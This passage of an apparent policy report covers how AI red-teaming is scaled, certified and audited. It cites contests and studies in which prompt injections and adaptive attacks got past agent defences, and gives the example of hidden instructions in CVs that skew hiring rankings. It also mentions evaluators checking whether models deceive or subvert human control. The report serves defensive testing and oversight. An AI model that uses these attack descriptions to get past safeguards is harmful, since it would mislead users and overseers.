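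For an attack in several stages, the result also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a harmful task with four stages. Testers start an agent ten times at each stage, and all 40 attempts fail. The developer wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 results support this claim for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10.

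The same test record can therefore be adequate for one product and useless for another. An attacker whose account is closed after each failure has to start again, while one who has already stolen a password can continue from that point. The calculation also assumes that the agent will perform no better at any stage in real use than it did in the test, which the test can't establish.

### Estimating what both teams missed

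Comparing the flaws found by two independent teams can show, within limits, how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, a second team finds 30 without seeing the first team's results, and 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 in total. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so about 42 remain unseen.

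Only this calculation quantifies what the testers missed, but it is very sensitive to how many flaws both teams found. If the teams had found 8 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimate would have been 150.

More seriously, it assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If a system has 20 obvious flaws that every team finds and 200 obscure ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding, each team would report about 30 flaws, with 20 or 21 in common. The formula would put the total at about 44, when there are really 220. Two teams that have read the same blog posts will find many of the same flaws and conclude that few are left. If the teams instead divide the work between them, they will share few findings, and the estimate can be too high.

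The provider must also leave the system unchanged until the second team has finished. Somebody also has to decide when two findings are the same flaw. If one team makes a chatbot reveal a card number in a poem and the other does it in a song, counting the two findings as one flaw increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Someone who doesn't benefit from a low estimate should make that decision.

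With a single team, the Good–Turing estimator can use the number of flaws found only once to estimate the chance of finding a new one. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes it as a method for estimating unseen species and applies the idea to knowledge that a language model has but hasn't shown. Suppose a team sorts 200 successful attacks by the flaw they exploit, and 10 of the flaws appear just once. The chance that the next success will reveal a new flaw is then about 10 in 200, or 5%. This estimate applies only to the same team working in the same way. An attacker with a different method might find a new flaw immediately.

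### What happened when people attacked in earnest

Evidence from large competitions suggests that small tests miss many failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, competing for $171,800 in prizes. Programs judged the attempts, and human experts decided appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. All 22 models failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

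The organisers then tried a selection of 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. The models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, a tester who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 61% chance of finding nothing. The contestants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would, but they had only one turn to succeed.

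CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which draws on the same contest, reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, while the reverse was less common. A small provider could therefore start with attacks that have already beaten a robust model and spend the rest of its budget on attacks designed for its own product.

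#### Defences that had passed fixed tests

Several studies have compared fixed attacks with attackers who adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Using automated search and a contest with more than 500 people, they got past most of these defences over 90% of the time. For two defences, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adaptive ones.

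CAISI found a similar jump when it tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of tasks and tried them on a separate set, where the best succeeded 81% of the time.

Later studies found smaller but still large effects. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a safeguard that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks failed in about one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports failure rates of up to 50% for defences that had done well on fixed tests. That experiment used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the figure probably overstates the average risk.

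More fixed prompts wouldn't have helped in any of these cases. A defence that stops 99% of known attacks will stop about 99% of them whether the tester sends 500 or 50,000, so the larger test only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. A minimum number of attempts is therefore of little use unless the standard also requires testers to adapt some of them to the defence.

Adaptive attacks don't always beat fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates adaptive attacks automatically, sometimes had a lower success rate than a simple fixed attack, mostly against weak defences. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so a provider should run both and report the higher success rate for each target. The paper also warns that a low rate holds only for the budget used, because an attacker with more resources might do better.

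Not every defence fails when attackers adapt. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes one that stopped 94% of fixed attacks and did only modestly worse against adaptive ones. The attackers could sometimes change what the system wrote, for instance by getting it to write a haiku, but all 12 of their attempts to gain its authority to act failed. Twelve failures alone would normally be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that untrusted text can't obtain that authority. The proof doesn't depend on the number of attempts, but it applies only if the real system matches the one in the proof.

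Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Their results show that testers must adapt their attacks to the defence, but not how large a budget a standard should require for testing a hiring system or a shop's chatbot.

### China's fixed numbers

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical criteria for coverage. It took effect on 1 November 2025, applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and supports the process for registering them with the authorities. An appendix lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, several kinds of discrimination, breaches of privacy and disclosure of trade secrets.

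The provider builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

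In the largest bank, each of the 17 risks concerning discrimination or prohibited content, including political content, needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

An auditor can check almost all of this by counting. The third bank is a particularly good idea because it prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. But only the 90% rule is in the main text. The bank sizes, the samples and the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so it is debatable whether they are binding.

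A model can also meet the overall pass mark while failing every question on some risks. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 20 on each of nine lesser risks, such as breaches of privacy. A model that gives unsafe answers to all 180 of these questions and safe answers to the rest has a failure rate of 9%. It would pass a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions about 95% of the time. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, though samples of about ten questions per risk would be too small to show much.

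The quotas set the number of questions but not their difficulty. Providers write the questions, and the standard suggests using a question bank to improve the model during training but doesn't require a separate bank for the final test. A model could therefore be tested on questions used to train it, a problem NIST's AITE programme avoids by using hidden data. Because the Chinese banks contain prepared questions, a service could also meet every quota without being tested against an attacker who reacts to its answers. The standard does require providers to monitor for malicious inputs once the service is running.

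### Quotas, risk and running out of findings

With a fixed quota, everybody knows in advance what testing will cost and can tell whether a provider has done enough to comply. A quota suits a regulator that must process hundreds of similar services, and it makes even the laziest providers do some testing. However, the same 2,000 questions are too many for a chatbot that recommends recipes and far too few for one that might help someone make a weapon. A quota also gives providers a reason to stop testing once they have met it.

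Under a risk-based rule, the amount of testing depends on the possible harm. Kaur shows how to calculate it. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that rate, the provider must test 915 prompts without getting a harmful response. If "unsafe" means 0.01%, the number rises to 92,097. The calculation is easy to follow, but the provider can shrink the test by choosing convenient assumptions. An auditor would have to challenge the assumed harm rate or the number of tries an attacker is likely to make, both of which are matters of judgement.

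Stopping when testers no longer find new flaws seems more natural, since the stopping point then depends on the system being tested. This would work well if systems had a limited stock of flaws that testers gradually exhausted. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that they do, suggesting that failures in a given field fall into recurring types and that new types become rarer as failures accumulate. But this is a postulate, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it by measuring how the number of known types grows.

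By contrast, in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successful attacks on every model increased roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing down. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers counted successful attacks and removed only exact duplicates, so rewordings of the same attack could count separately. A thousand successes could reflect anywhere from one flaw to a thousand. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests much repetition. A few skilled people also influenced the results disproportionately, so a team without them might have stopped finding successful attacks much earlier and wrongly concluded that it had tested enough.

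Silence is therefore a poor reason to stop early, but a late discovery is a good reason to continue. The three rules can be combined on that basis. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, already combines two of the ideas. It tests every risk category once, then spends more of its later attempts where it has found failures, while still returning to categories that it has hardly tested. A clause for a standard might read:

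> The provider shall test every combination of listed attack and listed harm at least once. It shall state how many attempts the attacker in its threat model could make and what chance of success it accepts, and shall calculate how many test attempts, all unsuccessful, would support that figure. If it cannot make that many, it shall state what other evidence it relies on. The testers shall use the whole search budget, and shall use at least half of it for attacks that they adapt to the system's answers. If they find a new type of weakness in the last quarter of the search, they shall extend the search by half its original length.

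The fractions are illustrative, and the provider would have to define a "type of weakness" before the search begins. An auditor could fail a provider on any of these sentences. For a very rare and serious harm, the sentence on other evidence would matter most, because the calculation will often require more attempts than anyone can make. The provider might then cite a design that gives the model no access to dangerous tools or data.

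The last sentence of the clause favors a team with no ideas, because the team will find nothing late in testing and so will finish on time. The planted weakness, a flaw that the provider hides in a copy of the system, partly addresses this problem. If the testers miss it, the auditor shouldn't accept their failure to find other flaws as evidence that the product is safe.

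## Who may test and who certifies the testers

A planted weakness can expose a poor red team, but only after the provider has hired it. The provider and the authorities need another way to judge a team's competence beforehand. Other industries rely on accredited laboratories and certifiers. AI could use the same institutions, but so far they mostly assess how companies are managed, and hardly anyone officially assesses the people who attack the models.

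### Who checks whom

Suppose a company wants outside proof that its CV-ranking software resists hidden instructions. A laboratory attacks the software and reports the results. A certifier compares the report with a standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial. In the EU, each member state appoints one national accreditation body. Public authorities there can still inspect the software after it goes on sale, even if the company holds a certificate.

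Nobody in this chain repeats the work of the level below. An assessor from the accreditation body may watch the laboratory at work and read some of its files, but won't attack the software. If the laboratory's method is weak and nobody notices, the certificate will be unreliable.

Several ISO/IEC standards set the rules for these bodies:

| Standard | Whom it covers | What accreditation under it supports | What remains open |
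|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | The laboratory can competently carry out the methods it is accredited for | Whether a product passed, and any method outside that list |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | The certifier applies a given standard consistently | Whether that standard is demanding |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | The certifier examines people fairly against a set list of skills | Whether the list is right, and how a person performs in a particular test |
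| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Bodies that audit AI management systems | The auditors know enough about AI to audit a company's procedures | Whether any model resists attack |

The laboratory standard is the most useful of the four for adversarial testing, but it fits only part of the work. A laboratory must show that its methods are valid and estimate the uncertainty of its results. It could do both for a fixed test, such as putting one hidden sentence into 1,000 CVs, but would struggle to do so for the ten-day search for that sentence, because the testers make up the method as they go.

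Accreditation covers only the methods on a laboratory's accredited list. A laboratory accredited to test network equipment can truthfully call itself accredited in a proposal to red-team a chatbot, so the buyer has to check whether the list includes red-teaming.

### What a management certificate covers

Most of the certificates that AI companies advertise are for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. According to CEPA, a policy institute, it requires companies to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those systems. Accreditation bodies can use it as a criterion, according to Singapore Standards eShop's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which iTeh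 Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes as the baseline.

Suppose the hiring company has a risk officer, lists hidden instructions in its risk register and has two interns test for them every March. The interns try ten sentences from a blog post, none of them works, and the risk officer signs the report. An auditor could find that the company assessed the risk, assigned the work and kept the records, even though a better-written hidden instruction would still put an unqualified applicant first.

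A good certifier would ask whether two interns are enough, but its job is to assess the company's procedures, and it doesn't attack the software. CEPA reports that Google has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for parts of its business. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate. The two facts are compatible because the certificate concerns management and the contest measured resistance to attack.

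A certificate may also come from a certifier that isn't accredited for that standard. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* states that the firm issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates but isn't currently accredited for that standard. The firm is accredited for other certification work. In the UK, the accreditation service UKAS accredited BSI in January 2026 as the first certifier under its ISO/IEC 42001 scheme. ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme* describes a Japanese scheme in which accredited bodies certify companies against the same standard.

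### A standard for ethicists but none for attackers

ISO/IEC 17024 would let a certifier examine individual red teamers, but the certifier would first need a list of what they should know and be able to do. JTC 21 has published such a list for one AI profession in EN 18274:2026, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists the main published and planned standards of JTC 21 and SC 42, and none of them sets competence requirements for adversarial testers.

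The nearest official precedent is the ISO/IEC 19896 series from conventional security, which sets competence requirements for people who test cryptographic modules or evaluate the security of IT products. Those testers work from detailed published criteria, which AI red teamers don't have. Private training companies sell certificates in AI red teaming, which a buyer can treat as evidence that the holder has passed a course.

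A committee could fairly easily list what a tester should know, including prompt injection, data poisoning, statistics and the law on handling illegal material. Testing whether a person can think of an attack that nobody has tried would be harder. An exam with a fixed set of vulnerable chatbots would soon have the same problem as a benchmark, because candidates would learn the answers from one another.

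### ISO/IEC 42007 and prEN 18285

A certification scheme sets out who assesses what, by which method, and how long the certificate lasts. ISO/IEC 42007 will give guidance on designing such schemes for AI systems. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, says the standard is meant to offer practical guidance to organisations that run conformity assessment and certification schemes. It could eventually include rules on testers.

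Work on ISO/IEC 42007 has been slow. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 42007* dates the proposal's ballot to July 2024 and the project's registration to November 2024. A committee draft went to ballot on 20 November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 42007*. The text has since become a Draft International Standard, which ISO's members examine before the text is finalised. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the deadline for public comments in Germany. SC 42 is writing the standard jointly with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

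ISO describes the document as "a high-level framework and guidance", so it probably won't state how many years' experience a red teamer needs. Whoever sets up a scheme for hiring software will have to decide that.

In July 2026, JTC 21 was still developing its own document, prEN 18285, *AI Conformity assessment framework*. Until it appears, European drafters have CEN/CLC/TR 17894, a technical report from 2024. According to the abstract in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, the report reviews how assessors can examine products, processes, management systems, organisations and persons. Because it is a technical report, it has no requirements against which anyone could certify a tester.

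### When providers assess themselves

The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems do without an outside assessor. Article 43 divides the systems into three groups.

For most uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and exam grading, the provider follows a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The same procedure applies even if the provider has followed no harmonised standard. No outsider has to look at the red-team results before the system goes on sale, though a market surveillance authority may ask for them later.

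Biometric systems, such as those that identify people in a crowd from their faces, are subject to a stricter rule. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

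For products such as medical devices, the product's own safety law usually determines whether a notified body takes part. If one does, it must also check compliance with the AI Act's requirements.

Under the rule for biometrics, once the Official Journal has cited standards on cybersecurity and the other subjects, a provider of face recognition that applies them all can skip assessment by a notified body. If the testing clause of prEN 18282 turns out weak, such a provider will face an easier test, and nobody outside the company will check it. The drafters should consider this when they decide how much to leave to the provider's judgement.

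Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body can ask for further evidence and tests, and must test the system itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. If nothing else settles whether the system complies, it can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. A red team with these powers could test a system far better than one that sees only the finished product.

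Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, carry liability insurance and employ enough people who know the relevant type of AI. It also bars them from consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A commercial red team often finds a weakness, advises the client on how to fix it and then tests the repair, but a notified body that did all three would be judging its own advice. The simplest solution is for the provider's hired red team to advise on repairs and for the notified body to do only the testing.

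Accreditation helps an organisation become a notified body but isn't required, because a member state can assess the applicant in another way. There are no notified bodies for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises these models, and the Code of Practice has its own terms for outside evaluators.

### How finance does it

The EU already requires some banks and other financial institutions to have skilled attackers test their systems. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select the institutions important enough to need this threat-led penetration testing. Those institutions must normally carry it out at least once every three years.

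A test under DORA runs roughly like this:

1. An outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and writes realistic scenarios.
2. A small control team inside the bank, which knows about the test, chooses scenarios. The authority has to approve the plan.
3. The red team attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, without warning to the staff who defend them.
4. Attackers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to repair what they found.
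5. The authority attests that the test followed the rules.

The attestation confirms that the bank conducted a proper test, not that the bank is secure. AI certificates would be better if they, too, confirmed only that a proper test was conducted.

Article 27 of DORA requires testers to be of the highest suitability and reputation, demonstrate expertise in red teaming, and carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. They must also either hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct. A separate EU regulation from 2025 requires an outside testing firm to have at least five references from earlier assignments. The team's manager needs five years' experience of such work, and at least two other testers need two years each.

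Banks may use their own staff as testers if the authority approves and finds no conflict of interest, but at least every third test must use external testers. The largest banks must use external testers every time. The intelligence firm must always be external.

That last rule is the most worth copying. The AI Act and the Code let the provider choose which attacker to simulate, whereas DORA gives the bank only partial control over that choice. A standard for hiring software could require someone other than the provider and the testers to write the threat model, which would cost a small fraction of what the test costs.

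The insurance rule would also be useful. When AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, the maintainer of the software project happened to refuse the malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted it, someone would have had a claim for damages, and a small red-teaming company in AISI's position might have been unable to pay.

The experience rules are harder to transfer because in 2026 hardly anyone has spent five years attacking AI agents, whereas many people have spent that long attacking corporate networks. Live testing is also less suitable for many AI systems. A bank can recover from a supervised break-in, but an applicant who misses out on a job because testers manipulated the ranking may never find out that they did.

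DORA's model depends on an authority that knows the institutions and has staff to follow each test. It would work for a few dozen AI companies but not for thousands of providers of hiring and grading software.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The makers of the most capable models have started to bring outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to do so in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. The arrangements that followed are contractual, and the two companies' terms differ considerably.

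#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations can go wrong, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says the team can't see customer data or legally privileged documents, and normally can't see how the models are built. Anthropic says it withholds the design because evaluators also work with its competitors and could leak it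 by accident. METR's other staff may not share in the team's work.

METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in categories the two agreed on beforehand, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs in one. METR may then comment publicly on the access it received. Anthropic compares the team to the resident examiners whom regulators station in large banks.

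METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the published evidence doesn't fully support the conclusions, but they have to trust METR for the rest.

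Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly to analyse data.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three are to examine how its models behave and whether its monitoring would catch misconduct:

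- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

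The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company would have trouble passing most tests of independence if its client had tried to buy it, though its technical work may still be good.

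Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

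Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism of this access from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This rule may well deter an employee who wants to report that a red team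 was told to stop early. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

#### Free work and paid work

An evaluator that takes no money from the developer it evaluates can't lose a fee by publishing bad news. But somebody has to pay its staff, and donations probably won't support enough teams to cover every major model. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or public money in the long run, but neither exists yet. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

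Besides money, social ties can make a tester dependent on the companies it assesses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that if METR had to be as independent as a financial auditor, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

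The second point is stronger, because Anthropic can dismiss its testers, which a bank can't do with its examiner. The first arises partly because few people understand these models, and most of them have worked with one another. METR has published unwelcome conclusions, including sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report. A rule barring testers who live with an employee of the company under test, or who recently worked there, would still be sensible, and a standard could easily include it.

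### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI law. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

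According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may not have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

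According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law requires "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in AI safety, and an audit consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Auditors of red teaming have no such standards, unlike accountants, so in 2028 two auditors could examine the same developer in very different ways and both claim to have complied.

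The audit is also narrower than its name suggests. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that it covers compliance with the law's framework requirements. If a developer's framework is vague, the auditor has little to check, and the task does not require the auditor to attack the model.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released by two members of Congress, would add the missing supervision of auditors. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire for their audits.

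The four arrangements differ on the points that most affect a tester's independence:

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | None; free use of models | No veto; the company can redact certain categories |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
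| Illinois auditor | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer pays a fee that can't depend on the result | The law sets publication rules; the developer keeps the full report |
| DORA tester | Live systems, under an authority's supervision | The bank pays | The bank and the authority receive the results |

METR has the greatest freedom to publish, and the Illinois auditor will have the strongest right to see documents. It would be reasonable to want one assessor to have both.

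### Levels of assurance

Auditors could report "We found no serious problem" after a week of interviews or after months inside a company, so several people have proposed grading audits by how deeply the auditors looked.

Anthropic uses three tiers for its evaluators. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which only METR has reached, combines those publication rights with employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviewed part of an earlier risk report under weaker terms. It received 110 extra pages and answers to more than 70 questions, but Anthropic could veto publication.

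In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more general scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Such a scale would help readers judge how far to rely on a clean report. But a buyer may think a high level means the model is safe, when it means the audit was thorough. An auditor could reach the highest level and still conclude that the model is dangerous. A certificate should therefore show the level and the result side by side. Transluce will do something similar in its report by using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document its working conditions.

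### Should testers need accreditation?

Accreditation would make red teams' evaluations easier to compare. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare. An accredited laboratory has to describe its method, keep records and handle complaints. If it cheats, the accreditation body can suspend it, whereas an unaccredited red team that writes a dishonest report mainly risks its reputation.

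The accreditation system is slow, however. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and UKAS accredited its first certifier for the standard about two years later. Accreditation bodies already had decades of experience with audits of management procedures, and they would start a programme for AI red teams with less experience.

Accreditation might also start too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI safety puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Accrediting a laboratory to measure this would make a guess look like a calibrated measurement. The objection is weaker for hidden instructions in CVs, where anyone can count how often an attack works. Even for the harder questions, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded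 Evaluations* (2026) suggests a way to begin, in which developers state specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

Formal requirements also keep out people with unusual backgrounds. A few skilled contestants had a disproportionate effect in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Some people who are good at talking a chatbot into misbehaving have no computer science degree and no employer who could supply five references. The DORA rules include an exception that would help here, which lets a bank in exceptional circumstances hire testers who miss some of the criteria if it takes measures against the resulting risks and records them.

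The most serious worry is that accreditation will reward credentials over findings. A committee can agree on a list of required diplomas much more easily than on who is good at finding flaws in AI systems, and once the list exists, companies will hire testers who meet it.

Accreditors could use planted weaknesses to test red teams. The laboratory standard already calls for laboratories to compare their performance with others where they can, usually by measuring the same sample. For red teams, the samples could be ten copies of a system, each with a different hidden weakness. Suppose a team must find at least eight to keep its accreditation. If each weakness is an independent trial, a team that finds 90% of them on average would pass about 93% of the time, compared with about 38% for a team that finds 70% and about 5% for one that finds half. The test should also include some copies with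 no planted weakness, so that a team can't pass by reporting a weakness in every copy.

This exam would be expensive, and the organisers would need new copies for every round. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI would be suitable organisers because they have attacked many models. The exam would measure only how well a team finds weaknesses that the organisers could think of. The result would still be better evidence of skill than a diploma, and people without formal technical training could pass.

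The rule would also avoid the Commission's objection to standards that regulate a provider's competence, because it belongs in a certification scheme, which governs the assessors. The product standard could omit any requirements on who is qualified. Accreditation could cover the organisation's records, insurance and independence, while the exam covered its ability to find weaknesses. An accredited organisation should remain free to bring in anyone for a particular search, as long as it supervises them and takes responsibility for their work.

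## What an auditor examines in a test record

Suppose the file for some hiring software records 11 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. The clause drafted earlier for such software allows 12, so the system passes if the reported number is reliable. The auditor has to find out whether it is, and can sensibly start with the version tested, because the rest of the file hardly matters if the provider attacked a different product from the one it sells.

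### The version tested and the version sold

Under the clause, the test log should already give the settings and the version of every component. For each file, the provider can also record a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the hashes in the log match those of the product on sale, the files are the same. A provider that rents its language model can't do this for the model, because the supplier holds the files. It can instead record the exact version name and ask the supplier to confirm in writing that nothing behind that name has changed.

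Matching files don't prove that the safeguards are switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk got worse retroactively. An auditor who only compared version numbers could easily have missed the gap too. It is safer to send the live product a harmless request that the classifier should block, and to check the classifier's log for a few randomly chosen days.

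The product and the test version can also have different tools. If the product can open links in a CV but the test version couldn't, an applicant can put the hidden instruction on a linked web page, and none of the 1,000 attempts covers that attack.

### Whether the rules came before the results

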